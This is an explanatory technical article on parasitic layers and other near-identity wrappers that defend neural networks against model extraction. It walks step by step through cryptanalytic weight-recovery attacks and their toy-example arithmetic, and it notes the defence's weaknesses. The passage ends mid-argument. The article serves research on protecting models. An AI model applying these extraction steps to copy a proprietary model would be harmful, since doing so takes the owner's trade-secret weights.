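# Near-Identity Wrappers as a Defence Against Model Extraction

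## What a near-identity wrapper is and what it is meant to protect

A near-identity wrapper is a small trained neural network whose output almost equals its input. The owner of a larger, more valuable network adds it before, inside or after that network to make it harder for outsiders to work out what the larger network contains, while barely changing its predictions. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposed the best-documented version, called parasitic layers. The paper evaluated them indirectly and left a real extraction attack to future work. No published attempt to recover weights by queries from a network with parasitic layers has come to light since.

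Below, the base model is the network the owner wants to protect, and the wrapped model is the base model together with its wrapper. Users and attackers query only the wrapped model.

### How a network computes

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another list, such as a score for each thing the image might show. It works in layers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) give the standard definition in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*: layer j multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of biases,

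f_j(x) = A_j·x + b_j,

and between one layer and the next the network applies an activation function to every number separately. The usual choice is ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit that computes one of these numbers is a neuron. Training sets the weights and biases (together, the parameters). The number of layers, their sizes and any constraints on the weights make up the architecture. In a convolutional layer, common in image models, the constraint is that one small filter of weights, say 5 × 5, slides across the whole input.

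Everything here is linear except ReLU, and ReLU consists of two straight lines joined at zero. So the whole network is linear in pieces. A toy network with one input and two neurons is enough to see it:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

When x is below 1, both neurons give zero, so the network's output is zero. Between 1 and 3, only one neuron is active and the output is 2x − 2. Above 3, both are active and the output is x + 1. The graph is three straight segments with corners at x = 1 and x = 3.

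An input at which a neuron switches on or off, like 1 or 3 here, is a critical point. When the network has many inputs instead of one, a neuron's critical points form a surface called its critical hyperplane. This surface is flat for first-layer neurons and bent for later ones, because earlier ReLUs change the slope of the later neurons' inputs.

We can place the wrapper w(x) = x + 0.1·ReLU(x − 2) in front of the toy network. It copies its input exactly up to 2 and returns a slightly larger value beyond that. For inputs between 0 and 4, it changes the final output by at most 0.2. But it also adds a new corner at 2 and moves the old corner at 3 to about 2.91, so the slopes change from 0, 2, 1 to 0, 2, 2.2, 1.1. A corner (or, in more dimensions, a surface) that the wrapper adds is called a decoy boundary. Chabanne and colleagues want their parasitic layers to produce decoy boundaries in a network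 with thousands of neurons, where nobody can read the boundaries off a graph.

### Three places for a wrapper

A wrapper at the input gives f(w(x)), as in the toy example, so the base model works on a slightly altered image. *Parasite* (2022), which builds on the 2020 proposal, puts convolutional wrappers at the input and changes them as the model runs. The defence is meant to stop attackers who measure electromagnetic emissions, and the evidence for it comes from simulation.

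When the wrapper is inside the base model, the formula becomes f2(w(f1(x))), where f1 is the layers before the wrapper and f2 is the layers after it. The wrapper then copies intermediate values that users never see. Parasitic layers, in their original form, are wrappers of this kind. A small convolutional network takes some or all of one layer's outputs and passes nearly the same values to the next layer. In input space, the wrapper's decoy boundaries bend where they cross the boundaries of earlier layers, much as the base model's own deeper boundaries do.

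The remaining option is to wrap the output, w(f(x)), so that the wrapper adjusts the answer just before the service returns it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, list perturbing and truncating responses among the things a defender can normally do. The effect of wrapping the output depends heavily on what the service returns. If users receive a probability for each class, small changes to the probabilities reach the attacker. If they receive only the name of the most likely class, a wrapper that preserves that class has no observable effect.

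### What an owner may want to keep secret

"Protecting the model" can mean at least three things, and a wrapper does not bear on them equally.

One thing the wrapper is meant to protect is the model's behaviour, meaning which answer it gives to which input. This behaviour is most of a commercial service's value, since a rival with a good imitation can skip much of the cost of collecting data, tuning and training. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) write in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that current legislation treats models as trade secrets, so an owner has no legal means of protecting a model that has leaked.

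The wrapper is also meant to protect the network's exact weights, although many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the toy network, 2·ReLU(x − 1) equals ReLU(2x − 2), so no query could distinguish a network built one way from a network built the other way. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes general ways to change a network without changing its function. One can scale up a neuron's incoming weights and bias and scale down its outgoing weights to match, reorder the neurons in a layer, or add neurons that never contribute. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can at best recover the weights up to such changes. Even so, the recovered weights let an attacker calculate adversarial examples (inputs with tiny alterations that cause a wrong answer) instead of searching for them, and look for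 traces of private training data.

The third target is the model's architecture, which some attacks need as a starting point. Attackers do not always have to steal it, since a few well-known designs account for most deployed models. *Side channel attacks for architecture extraction of neural networks*, a survey, treats recovering the architecture as a separate goal from recovering weights or inputs.

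A near-identity wrapper is meant mainly to protect a model's weights. It might also obscure the architecture somewhat, because it adds layers that an attacker would not expect. It is poorly suited to hiding the model's behaviour, which by definition it leaves almost unchanged.

### What an attacker can reach

The attacker with the least access can only send inputs to a service and read the answers. Parasitic layers are a defence against this kind of attacker. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish services that return just a label, a label with its score, the scores of a few top classes, the scores of all classes, or the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. Each of these generally gives the attacker more information than the one before.

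An attacker who holds the device a model runs on can learn more than the model's outputs. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who feeds chosen inputs to a microcontroller, reads its outputs and also records a physical signal such as its power consumption. The attacker recovers the weights one at a time, calculating the running sum that each possible value of a weight would produce for each known input and keeping the value whose predictions best match the recordings. This calculation requires knowing exactly which numbers enter the layer. Guiga's doctoral thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, therefore proposes putting a different wrapper at the input on each run, so that the attacker no longer knows what the first layer of the base model receives. The thesis supports this with two simulated attacks. It also states that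 the fixed wrappers of the original proposal do not stop attacks based on physical measurements.

Casalino and colleagues mention parasitic layers as an existing countermeasure but do not test them. They instead attack a defence that skips randomly chosen unimportant multiplications in the first layer. They target the first eight weights of each neuron in that layer and recover 96% of the important ones, although the defence was supposed to make recovery exponentially harder.

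Finally, the attacker may have the model file. Carlini and colleagues note that companies ship models on devices and try to obfuscate them. An attacker who extracts such a file already has the model's behaviour and the weights of both the base model and the wrapper, so the defender can only hide which weights belong to which. *MimosaNet* (2019) addressed a related situation, in which the owner shares a trained network openly but wants to make its original structure hard to reverse-engineer. It adds deceptive neurons that leave the network's response unchanged. The experiments covered toy problems and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

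### Copy training and weight recovery

Both of the main routes to extraction start from queries, and they have little else in common.

In copy training, the attacker collects inputs, queries the target for labels, and trains a new model on the labelled inputs. The new model need not resemble the target internally. This can take surprisingly few queries when the attacker has suitable unlabelled data. Jagielski and colleagues trained a target to 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then simulated an attacker who had the same training images without their labels. With the target's labels for only 250 of those images, the copy reached 87.98%, and with 4,000 it reached 93.29%. Giving the attacker the target's own training images is generous, and an attacker with worse data should expect to need more queries.

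Weight recovery calculates a model's weights instead of training a copy to imitate it. The attacker searches for critical points, calculates the weights from the change of slope at each one, and proceeds layer by layer. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained on MNIST, in under an hour with roughly three million queries. The result matched the original on every input to within 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, a far closer match than copy training achieves. The attack requires the architecture, freely chosen inputs and unprocessed outputs at high numerical precision, and it works only on piecewise linear networks. Carlini and colleagues think they could relax most of these requirements, but not the last. Decoy boundaries are supposed to obstruct this attack, since an attacker who collects critical points from a wrapped model collects the wrapper's along with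 the base model's.

### Agreement and accuracy

To say how good a copy is, one has to choose between two measures. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct label. Agreement, which much of the literature calls fidelity, is the share on which two models give the same label, whether or not it is correct. For N test inputs x_i with correct labels y_i, a base model f and a copy g:

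accuracy of g = (number of i with g(x_i) = y_i) / N

agreement of g with f = (number of i with g(x_i) = f(x_i)) / N

Suppose the base model labels 90 of 100 images correctly. One copy gets the same 90 right, repeats 8 of the 10 mistakes and gives different wrong labels to the other two images. Its accuracy is 90% and its agreement with the base model is 98%. A second copy gets 95 right, including 88 that the base model got right and 7 that it got wrong. On the three images that both mislabel, the two models give the same wrong label once. The second copy's accuracy is therefore 95% and its agreement 89%. Someone who wants a product to sell would choose the second copy for its accuracy, while someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the base model would choose the first because it reproduces more of the base model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

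Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so saying that two models "agree" means little without specifying those inputs. When Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the copies reached about 93.4% agreement on ordinary test images, where accuracy was about 90%. Agreement fell to 60.2% on random noise.

The owner of a wrapped model wants it to agree closely with the base model, or users will notice the wrapper. But the wrapper must still alter the function enough to hinder an attacker. Zhao and colleagues describe this trade-off between usefulness and protection as a problem for extraction defences in general, and it is especially direct for a near-identity wrapper. If w(x) = x for every input, the wrapper has no effect on users or attackers. Chabanne and colleagues, in the 2021 version of their paper, note that a convolutional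 network can also learn the identity so well that its decoy boundaries end up far from any realistic input, or right beside the base model's own boundaries and almost parallel to them. An attacker would then probably never notice them. Their remedy is to train the wrapper towards a slightly noisy copy of its input. More noise puts the decoys where an attacker will encounter them, but it also risks more wrong answers for users. It is an open question whether some amount of noise would make the weights much harder to extract with little harm to users. Protecting the behaviour looks unpromising from the outset, because an attacker who sends queries gets the same faithful answers as everybody else.

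## How weights are recovered from a network's outputs

Chabanne and colleagues designed parasitic layers against a family of attacks that compute a network's weights from the corners in its output. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) gave a method for networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of neurons between input and output). They assumed a service that returns both its answer and the answer's gradient (its slope with respect to every input), which some services might offer as an explanation. Jagielski and colleagues instead estimated slopes from ordinary outputs. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that the corners usually determine the weights of deeper networks too, although their program recovered at most two layers. The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues went further in practice,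 and Chabanne and colleagues describe it in the most detail.

Carlini and colleagues treat recovering the weights as codebreaking, with the weights as the secret key. A codebreaker who can choose messages and see their encryptions tries to work out the key. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand this kind of attack, so it would be surprising if neural networks withstood it without being designed to.

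### What the attacker needs

The attacker must know the network's architecture, be able to submit any input, and see the unprocessed outputs. Her inputs need not be valid images, so a pixel can have a brightness of −40. She needs only one output number, even if the network produces more. The network uses only ReLU activations and computes its outputs in 64-bit arithmetic.

The layers are also fully connected, so every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Any convolutional layer can be written in this form, but Rolnick and Körding point out that their method then treats each position of the sliding filter as a separate neuron, and an image has a great many positions. Their algorithm does not work with pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches of it.

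Knowing the architecture is less essential than the rest, since Rolnick and Körding infer it from the corners. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) also addresses this problem.

### Critical points and critical hyperplanes

V(η; x) is the input to neuron η's ReLU when the network's input is x. The critical hyperplane of η is the set of all x for which V(η; x) = 0. For a first-layer neuron with weights A and bias b, this condition is A·x + b = 0, which defines a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. An attacker who knows this surface can work out A and b, but only up to a common factor, because multiplying both by the same nonzero number doesn't change the surface.

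A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to follow the whole attack:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2).

Neuron P receives 2x1 − x2 − 1, so its critical hyperplane is the line 2x1 − x2 = 1. Neuron Q receives x1 + x2, so its critical hyperplane is the line x1 + x2 = 0.

Deeper hyperplanes bend where neurons in earlier layers switch on or off. For example, a second-layer neuron R might add the outputs of P and Q and subtract 1. Where P is off and Q is on, R's critical points satisfy x1 + x2 = 1. Where both are on, the condition becomes 3x1 − 2 = 0, or x1 = 2/3. So R's critical hyperplane runs diagonally until it meets P's line at (2/3, 1/3), then vertically until it meets Q's line at (2/3, −2/3), where it turns again.

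Rolnick and Körding proved that this holds for almost all networks, provided that the output has a different slope in each neighbouring region. A neuron's critical hyperplane bends exactly where it meets the critical hyperplane of a neuron in an earlier layer. If two hyperplanes cross and one bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The sharpness of a bend depends on the weight between the two neurons, so an attacker can calculate that weight from the bend.

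### Finding a critical point

The attacker picks a line through the input space and looks for points where the output's slope along that line changes. Suppose she fixes x2 = 1 and varies x1. The output is 0 for x1 below −1, −x1 − 1 between −1 and 1, and 5x1 − 7 above 1. She does not know these formulas, but she can estimate the slope anywhere by querying two nearby inputs and dividing the change in output by the distance between them. She finds a slope of −1 at x1 = 0 and a slope of 5 at x1 = 2, so there must be a corner between them.

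The attacker could now halve the interval repeatedly, keeping the half that contains a change of slope, as Milli and colleagues do. Carlini and colleagues use a faster method. They extend the two straight pieces and calculate where the pieces cross. The piece through x1 = 0 is −x1 − 1 and the piece through x1 = 2 is 5x1 − 7, so they meet at x1 = 1, where both equal −2. The attacker then queries (1, 1). If the output is −2, she accepts the point as critical. Otherwise, the interval contains more than one corner and she has to split it.

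This check can fail, as it does in this example from the toy network. Suppose she starts from x1 = −3, where the output and the slope are both 0, and from x1 = 2, where the output is 3 and the slope is 5. The lines through these points meet at x1 = 1.4, where their height is 0. The network's output at (1.4, 1) is also 0, so she accepts a critical point that does not exist and misses the two real ones. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge such errors but found them rare in practice.

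A more basic limit is that a search can only find corners it comes across. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with one narrow hidden layer whose output is zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs. If each input number can take p values, recovering such a network with 3k neurons can require on the order of pᵏ queries. For 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so a network with 12 neurons can require billions of queries. No attack is therefore guaranteed to recover every network quickly. This is of little use to a defender, though, because a part of the network that affects the output on so few inputs contributes almost nothing to its predictions.

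### From a change of slope to weights

At the critical point (1, 1), neuron P is just switching and neuron Q is on. The slope is a pair of numbers, one for each input. Where P is off, the slope is (−1, −1), which comes entirely from Q. Where P is on, the slope is 3·(2, −1) + (−1, −1) = (5, −4). Subtracting the slope with P off from the slope with P on gives (6, −3).

Q's contribution cancels, leaving P's weights (2, −1) multiplied by 3, the weight from P to the output. The attacker cannot separate these two factors, but she does not need to, because the ratio −3/6 = −0.5 is the true ratio of P's weights.

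The position of the critical point determines the bias. If she scales P's weights to (1, −0.5), they contribute 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at (1, 1). P's input is zero there, so the bias on this scale is −0.5. The true bias is −1, so the scaled bias is half its true value, as are the scaled weights. The other critical point on the same line is (−1, 1), where the slope jumps from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), so Q has a weight ratio of 1 and a bias of 0.

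In general, let α₊ⁱ and α₋ⁱ be the slopes with respect to input i on the two sides of neuron j's critical hyperplane. For a first-layer neuron,

(α₊ᵏ − α₋ᵏ) / (α₊ⁱ − α₋ⁱ) = A_jk / A_ji,

where A_jk is the weight from input k to neuron j. The version of this formula in the parasitic-layers paper has a misprint. Its numerator and denominator each subtract a slope from itself, which gives 0/0. The second slope in each should be the one on the other side of the boundary.

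Real computers round their results, so very small steps give unreliable slopes. To take larger steps, Carlini and colleagues move away from the critical point along one input at a time and measure the slope along that input. For the toy network, this gives slope changes of 6 and 3, but does not show whether the two weights have the same sign. In one more measurement, both inputs increase together and the slope changes by 3. This equals 6 − 3, not 6 + 3, so the weights have opposite signs.

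Milli and colleagues show that an attacker who can see gradients can recover a hidden layer of h neurons with a number of queries that grows like h·log h, regardless of how many inputs the network has. An attacker who sees only outputs needs that many queries multiplied by the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST image.

### Which points belong to which neuron

In a larger network, the attacker does not know which neuron, or even which layer, each critical point comes from. For a network with N neurons, Carlini and colleagues collect many more than N·log N points, so that each neuron should account for at least two of them. They then treat each point as though it came from the first layer and compute a row of weights from it.

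Two points on the boundary of the same first-layer neuron give the same row, up to a scale factor, because that boundary is flat. This almost never happens for a deeper neuron, because different first-layer neurons are on at the two points and change how it responds to the inputs. The attacker therefore keeps the rows that recur and sets the others aside for later layers. Rolnick and Körding do this sorting geometrically, by fitting a flat surface at each point and testing whether the network also has corners far away on that surface.

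Chabanne and colleagues aim their decoy boundaries at this stage. But the attack already filters out boundaries from other layers, so we can't tell from the number of decoys alone how much harder the filtering becomes.

### Why finding the signs took exponential work

The slopes determine a neuron's weights and bias only up to a common factor. The next layer's weights can compensate for a positive factor, but a negative factor swaps the sides on which the neuron is on and off. For P, the attacker has to choose between the weights (1, −0.5) with bias −0.5 and the weights (−1, 0.5) with bias 0.5, which both give the same critical line.

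She can settle this by changing P's input while holding Q's input fixed. She starts at (1, 1), where the output is −2, then tries (2, 0) and (0, 2). Q's input, x1 + x2, is 2 at all three points. The output is 7 at (2, 0) and still −2 at (0, 2). So P is on at (2, 0) and off at (0, 2), which fits the first choice and rules out the second. To test Q the same way, she starts at (−1, 1) and tries (0, 3) and (−2, −1).

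The test works because there are as many inputs as neurons. If we add a third neuron to the toy network, holding two neurons fixed generally fixes both inputs, so the third neuron cannot change. Carlini and colleagues call a network expansive if some layer has more neurons than the layer before it, and they say that almost all interesting networks are expansive. Even when layers never widen, the test can fail beyond the first layer, because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so some combinations of values cannot occur.

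For expansive networks, Carlini and colleagues resort to testing every combination of signs, of which a layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ. The attacker first collects many critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. She follows that neuron's hyperplane until it meets a boundary she already knows, finds where it continues after the bend, and repeats. She stops when each neuron in the current layer has been on at some of the points and off at others. Then, for each combination of signs, she computes the current layer's outputs h at all of these points. If the combination is right, a single list of weights w and a single bias b will satisfy w·h + b = 0 at every point, which is almost certainly impossible if the combination is wrong.

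Testing another combination of signs requires no new queries, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of neurons. But the computation doubles with each neuron added to the layer. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 128 have about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many to try. Rolnick and Körding had proposed finding the signs by solving equations that describe how the next layer's hyperplanes bend, but their experiments went no deeper than the second layer.

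### Peeling off the layer

The attacker now knows P and Q up to positive factors, and only the output layer is missing. She writes the network as

a·ReLU(x1 − 0.5x2 − 0.5) + c·ReLU(x1 + x2) + e

and solves for a, c and e with three outputs that she already has from the sign tests. The output of 0 at (−2, −1), where both neurons are off, gives e = 0. The output of −2 at (0, 2) gives 2c = −2, so c = −1. The output of 7 at (2, 0) gives 1.5a − 2 = 7, so a = 6. Her copy has different weights from the original and computes exactly the same function.

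In a deeper network, the attacker would use the recovered layer to calculate what the next layer receives for any input, and then repeat the attack on the remaining layers. But she controls only the original inputs, so she can no longer change the values entering a layer one at a time. Carlini and colleagues instead take small steps from an input in random directions, calculate how each step changes the values entering the layer, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights.

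About half the neurons in the previous layer are off at a typical point and pass nothing on, so the attacker can't learn the weights on their connections from that point. The attacker has to combine several points to recover each row. Suppose one point gives (1, −0.5, ?, 3) and another gives (?, 1, 4, −6). In the two places where both have entries, the second is −2 times the first. Dividing the second row by −2 and merging gives (1, −0.5, −2, 3). If no single factor had fitted both places, the points would have come from different neurons, so merging also helps the attacker sort the points by neuron.

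Errors in the recovered weights grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues describe an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights that grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to make the third unrecoverable. To correct this, they calculate where the recovered neuron's critical points should be, search for the real ones nearby, and solve for the weights again. This reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better. Some of these searches find a different neuron's critical point, so the final calculation has to tolerate bad points.

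### What the attack achieved in 2020

Carlini and colleagues measure success by how closely the outputs of the copy g match those of the original f. The two are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

for an input x drawn from that set. With δ = 0, ε is a limit on the error at every input in the set, and the last column of the table gives upper bounds on it. In the first column, 784-32-1 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output.

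| Network | Weights | Queries (approx.) | Largest possible error (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

(The paper prints 420 for the fourth network, but 10·20 + 20·20 + 20·1 is 620.)

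This was a large improvement on the earlier attacks. In the paper's comparison, Rolnick and Körding's method used about 4 million queries on the 10-10-10-1 network and left a possible error of about 0.09. On the 10-20-20-1 network, it failed all ten times.

The networks are still small, with at most three hidden layers and at most 128 neurons in a layer. Deeper networks also needed more queries per weight, between about 90 and 310, compared with 24 to 30 for the two networks with a single hidden layer. Only 10-20-20-1 has a layer wider than the one before it. The largest networks in the table therefore have shapes that allow the efficient sign test, and the results do not show that the 2020 attack could recover a wide expansive network. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists later attacks that find signs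 more efficiently, reach deeper networks or need only labels.

Carlini and colleagues did not test any defences, but they wrote that adding noise during the computation, or returning only the label, would easily break the attack as they presented it. Near (1, 1), a step of 0.001 in x1 changes the toy network's output by 0.001 on one side of the corner and 0.005 on the other, so random noise of about 0.005 in each answer would hide the corner. A fixed wrapper, even one trained towards a noisy copy of its input, gives the same answer whenever the attacker repeats a query. She can therefore measure slopes as precisely as before, but she has to deal with the extra corners.

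## Building and placing the wrapper

Chabanne and colleagues build parasitic layers from small convolutional networks, which learn to copy their input very easily.

### How a convolutional network learns to copy

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to output whatever image they received. After training on 60,000 MNIST digits, every network in the comparison copied new digits well, but only the convolutional network produced reasonable copies of images that were not digits.

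They then cut the training set to a single image of a 7. Convolutional networks with up to five layers still learned to copy other images fairly accurately, apart from small faults at the edges. A 20-layer network returned the 7 whatever the input, and networks of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors. Fully connected networks did not learn to copy. For unfamiliar images, the shallow ones returned noise and the deep ones returned the 7.

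One image can be enough to teach a convolutional layer to copy its input, because the layer uses the same filter everywhere. On a 28 × 28 image, a 5 × 5 filter covers 784 different patches, and its 25 weights must return the middle pixel of each. Zhang and colleagues prove that training a single convolutional layer must produce an exact copy if the patches are varied enough. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels, about 615,000 in all, so one image leaves most of them undetermined.

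The simplest copying filter has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. ReLU would delete any negative numbers, but a network can carry them in a second channel (a channel is one of the grids of numbers that a layer produces in parallel):

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = −3, this gives 0 − 3 = −3. Two channels are therefore enough for a greyscale image in principle. However, Zhang and colleagues found that networks with three channels, trained on the single 7, often lost the middle of the picture, and they found no evidence that trained networks copy in this way. Chabanne and colleagues still use two channels in the hidden layers because they train on thousands of examples.

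### Why a perfect copy hides nothing

Consider the one-number wrapper

w(x) = ReLU(x + 10) − 10.

The wrapper returns exactly x for x between 0 and 1. Its corner is at x = −10. If the wrapper comes after one of the base model's ReLUs, x is never negative, so no query can reach the corner. If the wrapper is at the input, an attacker can reach the corner by submitting −10 or avoid it by keeping to ordinary inputs. A trained network can do the same thing by using large biases to shift all its values up until every ReLU is active, then using the last bias to shift them back down.

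Decoy boundaries right beside real ones are no more useful. Take neuron P from the toy network of the previous section, which receives z = 2x1 − x2 − 1 and outputs h = ReLU(z). Suppose the wrapper replaces h with

w(h) = ReLU(h − 0.001) + 0.001.

This equals 0.001 when z is below 0.001, and z when it is above. P's old boundary disappears, and a parallel one appears a tiny distance away. An attacker who finds the new boundary recovers P's weights as accurately as before (up to the usual common factor), but the recovered bias is off by 0.001.

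A wrapper may add no boundary at all. A ReLU outputs no negative numbers, so a chain of layers after it that each use the simplest copying filter just applies ReLU repeatedly, and ReLU(ReLU(z)) = ReLU(z). This perfect copy uses no biases, which matters because Chabanne and colleagues limit the biases as well as adding noise to the training targets.

### The recipe

In their experiments, they built and inserted a wrapper roughly as follows.

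1. Draw 10,000 random 16 × 16 grids of numbers between 0 and 1. These are the training inputs.
2. Draw a single 16 × 16 grid N of Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Add this same grid to every input to get the training targets.
3. Train a network of four convolutional layers, with 5 × 5 filters and 2, 2, 2 and 1 output channels, to turn each input into its target. Either remove the biases or keep their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) below 0.05.
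4. Choose a layer of the base model, take 256 of its outputs, and arrange them in a 16 × 16 square.
5. Pass the square through the wrapper and send the results on to the base model's next layer in place of the originals.

Some versions also have batch normalisation after each convolution. This step rescales each channel's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies them by one trained number and adds another.

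The wrapper's four layers have only 300 weights (50, 100, 100 and 50) and at most seven biases. They add 1,792 ReLU units, because each of the seven channels has a unit at each of 256 positions. This count assumes that the layers pad the edges of the grid with zeros to keep it at 16 × 16. Without padding, the grid would shrink to 12, 8 and then 4 across, too small for the last filter. The count also assumes a ReLU after the last convolution, as in the diagrams and formula of Chabanne and colleagues. Without that ReLU, there would be 1,536 units. By comparison, the largest network that Carlini and colleagues recovered in 2020 had 128 hidden neurons.

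### What the noise and the bias limits achieve

The noise has to be the same for every training example. Fresh noise for each example would average out during training, and the network would learn simply to copy its input. But a network could reproduce fixed noise by adding constants through its biases, which would only shift the decision boundaries. Chabanne and colleagues limit the biases to block this solution, so that the filters have to change.

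Without biases or batch normalisation, the wrapper g cannot add a constant at all. Multiplying the input of a convolution by some c ≥ 0 multiplies its output by c, and the same is true of ReLU, so for the whole wrapper

g(c·x) = c·g(x).

Setting c = 0 gives g(0) = 0, whereas the target for an all-zero input is N. The error g(x) − x also scales with the input, so an input one tenth as large has one tenth of the distortion. Chabanne and colleagues make the same point for a single layer with weight matrix C. They write the training task as

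Σ_k C_ik·x_k = x_i + N_i

and note that no C satisfies this for every x, because N is the only term that does not depend on the input. They conclude that the network will learn x + N*(x) instead, where N* is close to N but varies with the input. The new boundaries then cannot be shifted copies of the old ones and must cross them.

The weak step is the claim that N* will be close to N. A network that cannot fit the noise may leave it unfitted, and the plain copying filter, for which N* is zero everywhere, has no biases and so satisfies every limit. Convolutional layers are also badly suited to fitting this noise, because they apply the same filter and bias at every position, while N has a different value at each of its 256 positions. One shared constant can match only the average of N, which is typically around 0.2/√256 ≈ 0.013. The zeros around the edges do let a network treat some positions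 differently, and the 20-layer networks of Zhang and colleagues used them to build the image of a 7 from the borders inwards, but four layers with 300 weights can probably do much less of this. Chabanne and colleagues themselves suggest that their bias-free wrappers end up closer to the identity. The figure of 0.2 therefore describes the training targets, and an owner has to measure g(x) − x directly to find out how far a finished wrapper differs from the identity.

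Batch normalisation complicates this further. Chabanne and colleagues add it to keep the decoy boundaries near the data, since a ReLU switches at 0 and batch normalisation centres the values there. But it also brings the constants back. In use, it computes

γ·(x − E)/√(V + ε) + β,

where E and V are the stored mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are the trained numbers. When x = 0, the result is generally not zero. Any bias in the convolution just before it cancels out, because the bias raises x and E by the same amount. So limiting or removing those biases makes no difference to what the wrapper can compute, and only a limit on batch normalisation's own β would help. Chabanne and colleagues use the letter β for both quantities and do not say whether the limit covers both. It can hardly cover the last one. If the training inputs average 0.5,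 the final β has to be near 0.5 for the wrapper to copy them.

The idea of adding noise comes from *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018), a paper on making networks resist adversarial examples. Rakin and colleagues replace a value v inside the network (by default, one of its weights) with v + α·η, where η is random noise and the coefficient α is learned for each layer. Chabanne and colleagues describe this noise as fixed, but Rakin and colleagues treat η as a random variable. They keep the noise on when the model is in use, whereas a finished parasitic layer contains no randomness.

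Rakin and colleagues also found that training tends to remove noise. When they trained a network normally, α fell below 0.01 in every layer. To keep α substantial in the early layers, they had to train on adversarial examples generated with the noise switched on. A parasitic layer's training includes nothing similar to preserve its decoy boundaries. The layer is trained only to approximate x + N, and it can come fairly close by copying x.

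### A two-input wrapper with a useful decoy

It is easy to write down by hand what the training is supposed to find. For two inputs, let

g(x1, x2) = (x1 + 0.1·ReLU(x1 − x2), x2).

If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the wrapper changes x1 by at most 0.1, and it changes nothing when x1 ≤ x2. Its decoy boundary is the line x1 = x2, which runs diagonally through the middle of the unit square. The wrapper has no biases, so g(c·x) = c·g(x) holds here too.

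We can put this wrapper in front of the toy network

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2).

Above the diagonal, where x1 < x2, nothing changes. Below it, P receives 2.2x1 − 1.2x2 − 1. Inside the square, P's boundary was a straight line from (0.5, 0) to (1, 1). It now starts at about (0.455, 0) and still reaches (1, 1), where it crosses the diagonal and bends. An attacker who measures the slopes at a point on the part below the diagonal gets a weight ratio of −1.2/2.2 ≈ −0.55 instead of −0.5.

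The decoy looks like an ordinary neuron. Where P is off and Q is on, the slope of the output is (−1, −1) above the diagonal and (−1.1, −0.9) below it. The attacker takes the difference, (−0.1, 0.1), and computes a neuron with weights in the ratio 1 to −1 and no bias. She would be right that this neuron exists and comes before P, but she would not know that it belongs to the wrapper.

The example also shows that the base model can amplify a small wrapper error. At (1, 0), the wrapper changes the first input from 1 to 1.1, and the output rises from 2 to 2.5. Limiting |g(x) − x| therefore does not limit the change in the output, so the owner has to test the wrapped model as a whole.

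### Are the added boundaries distinct from the real ones?

Decoy boundaries would be little use if they coincided with each other or with the base model's boundaries. Chabanne and colleagues argue that they are very unlikely to coincide. They place the wrapper after the base model's first layer, assume that the second layer has fewer neurons than the first, and analyse the wrapper's first convolution.

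The main assumption is that the rows of the first layer's weight matrix are linearly independent, so no row is a linear combination of the others. Anyone, including the attacker, can then choose an input that gives the first-layer neurons any desired values.

If a wrapper neuron W had the same boundary as a first-layer neuron B, W's input would have to be zero whenever B's is. Suppose a network input gives the value 1 to one neuron that feeds W, other than B, and the value 0 to all the others. B's input is then zero and W's input is F + β, where F is W's weight on that one neuron and β is W's bias, so F must equal −β. The same argument applies to every neuron other than B that feeds W, so with a 5 × 5 filter that includes B, 24 weights would all have to equal −β.

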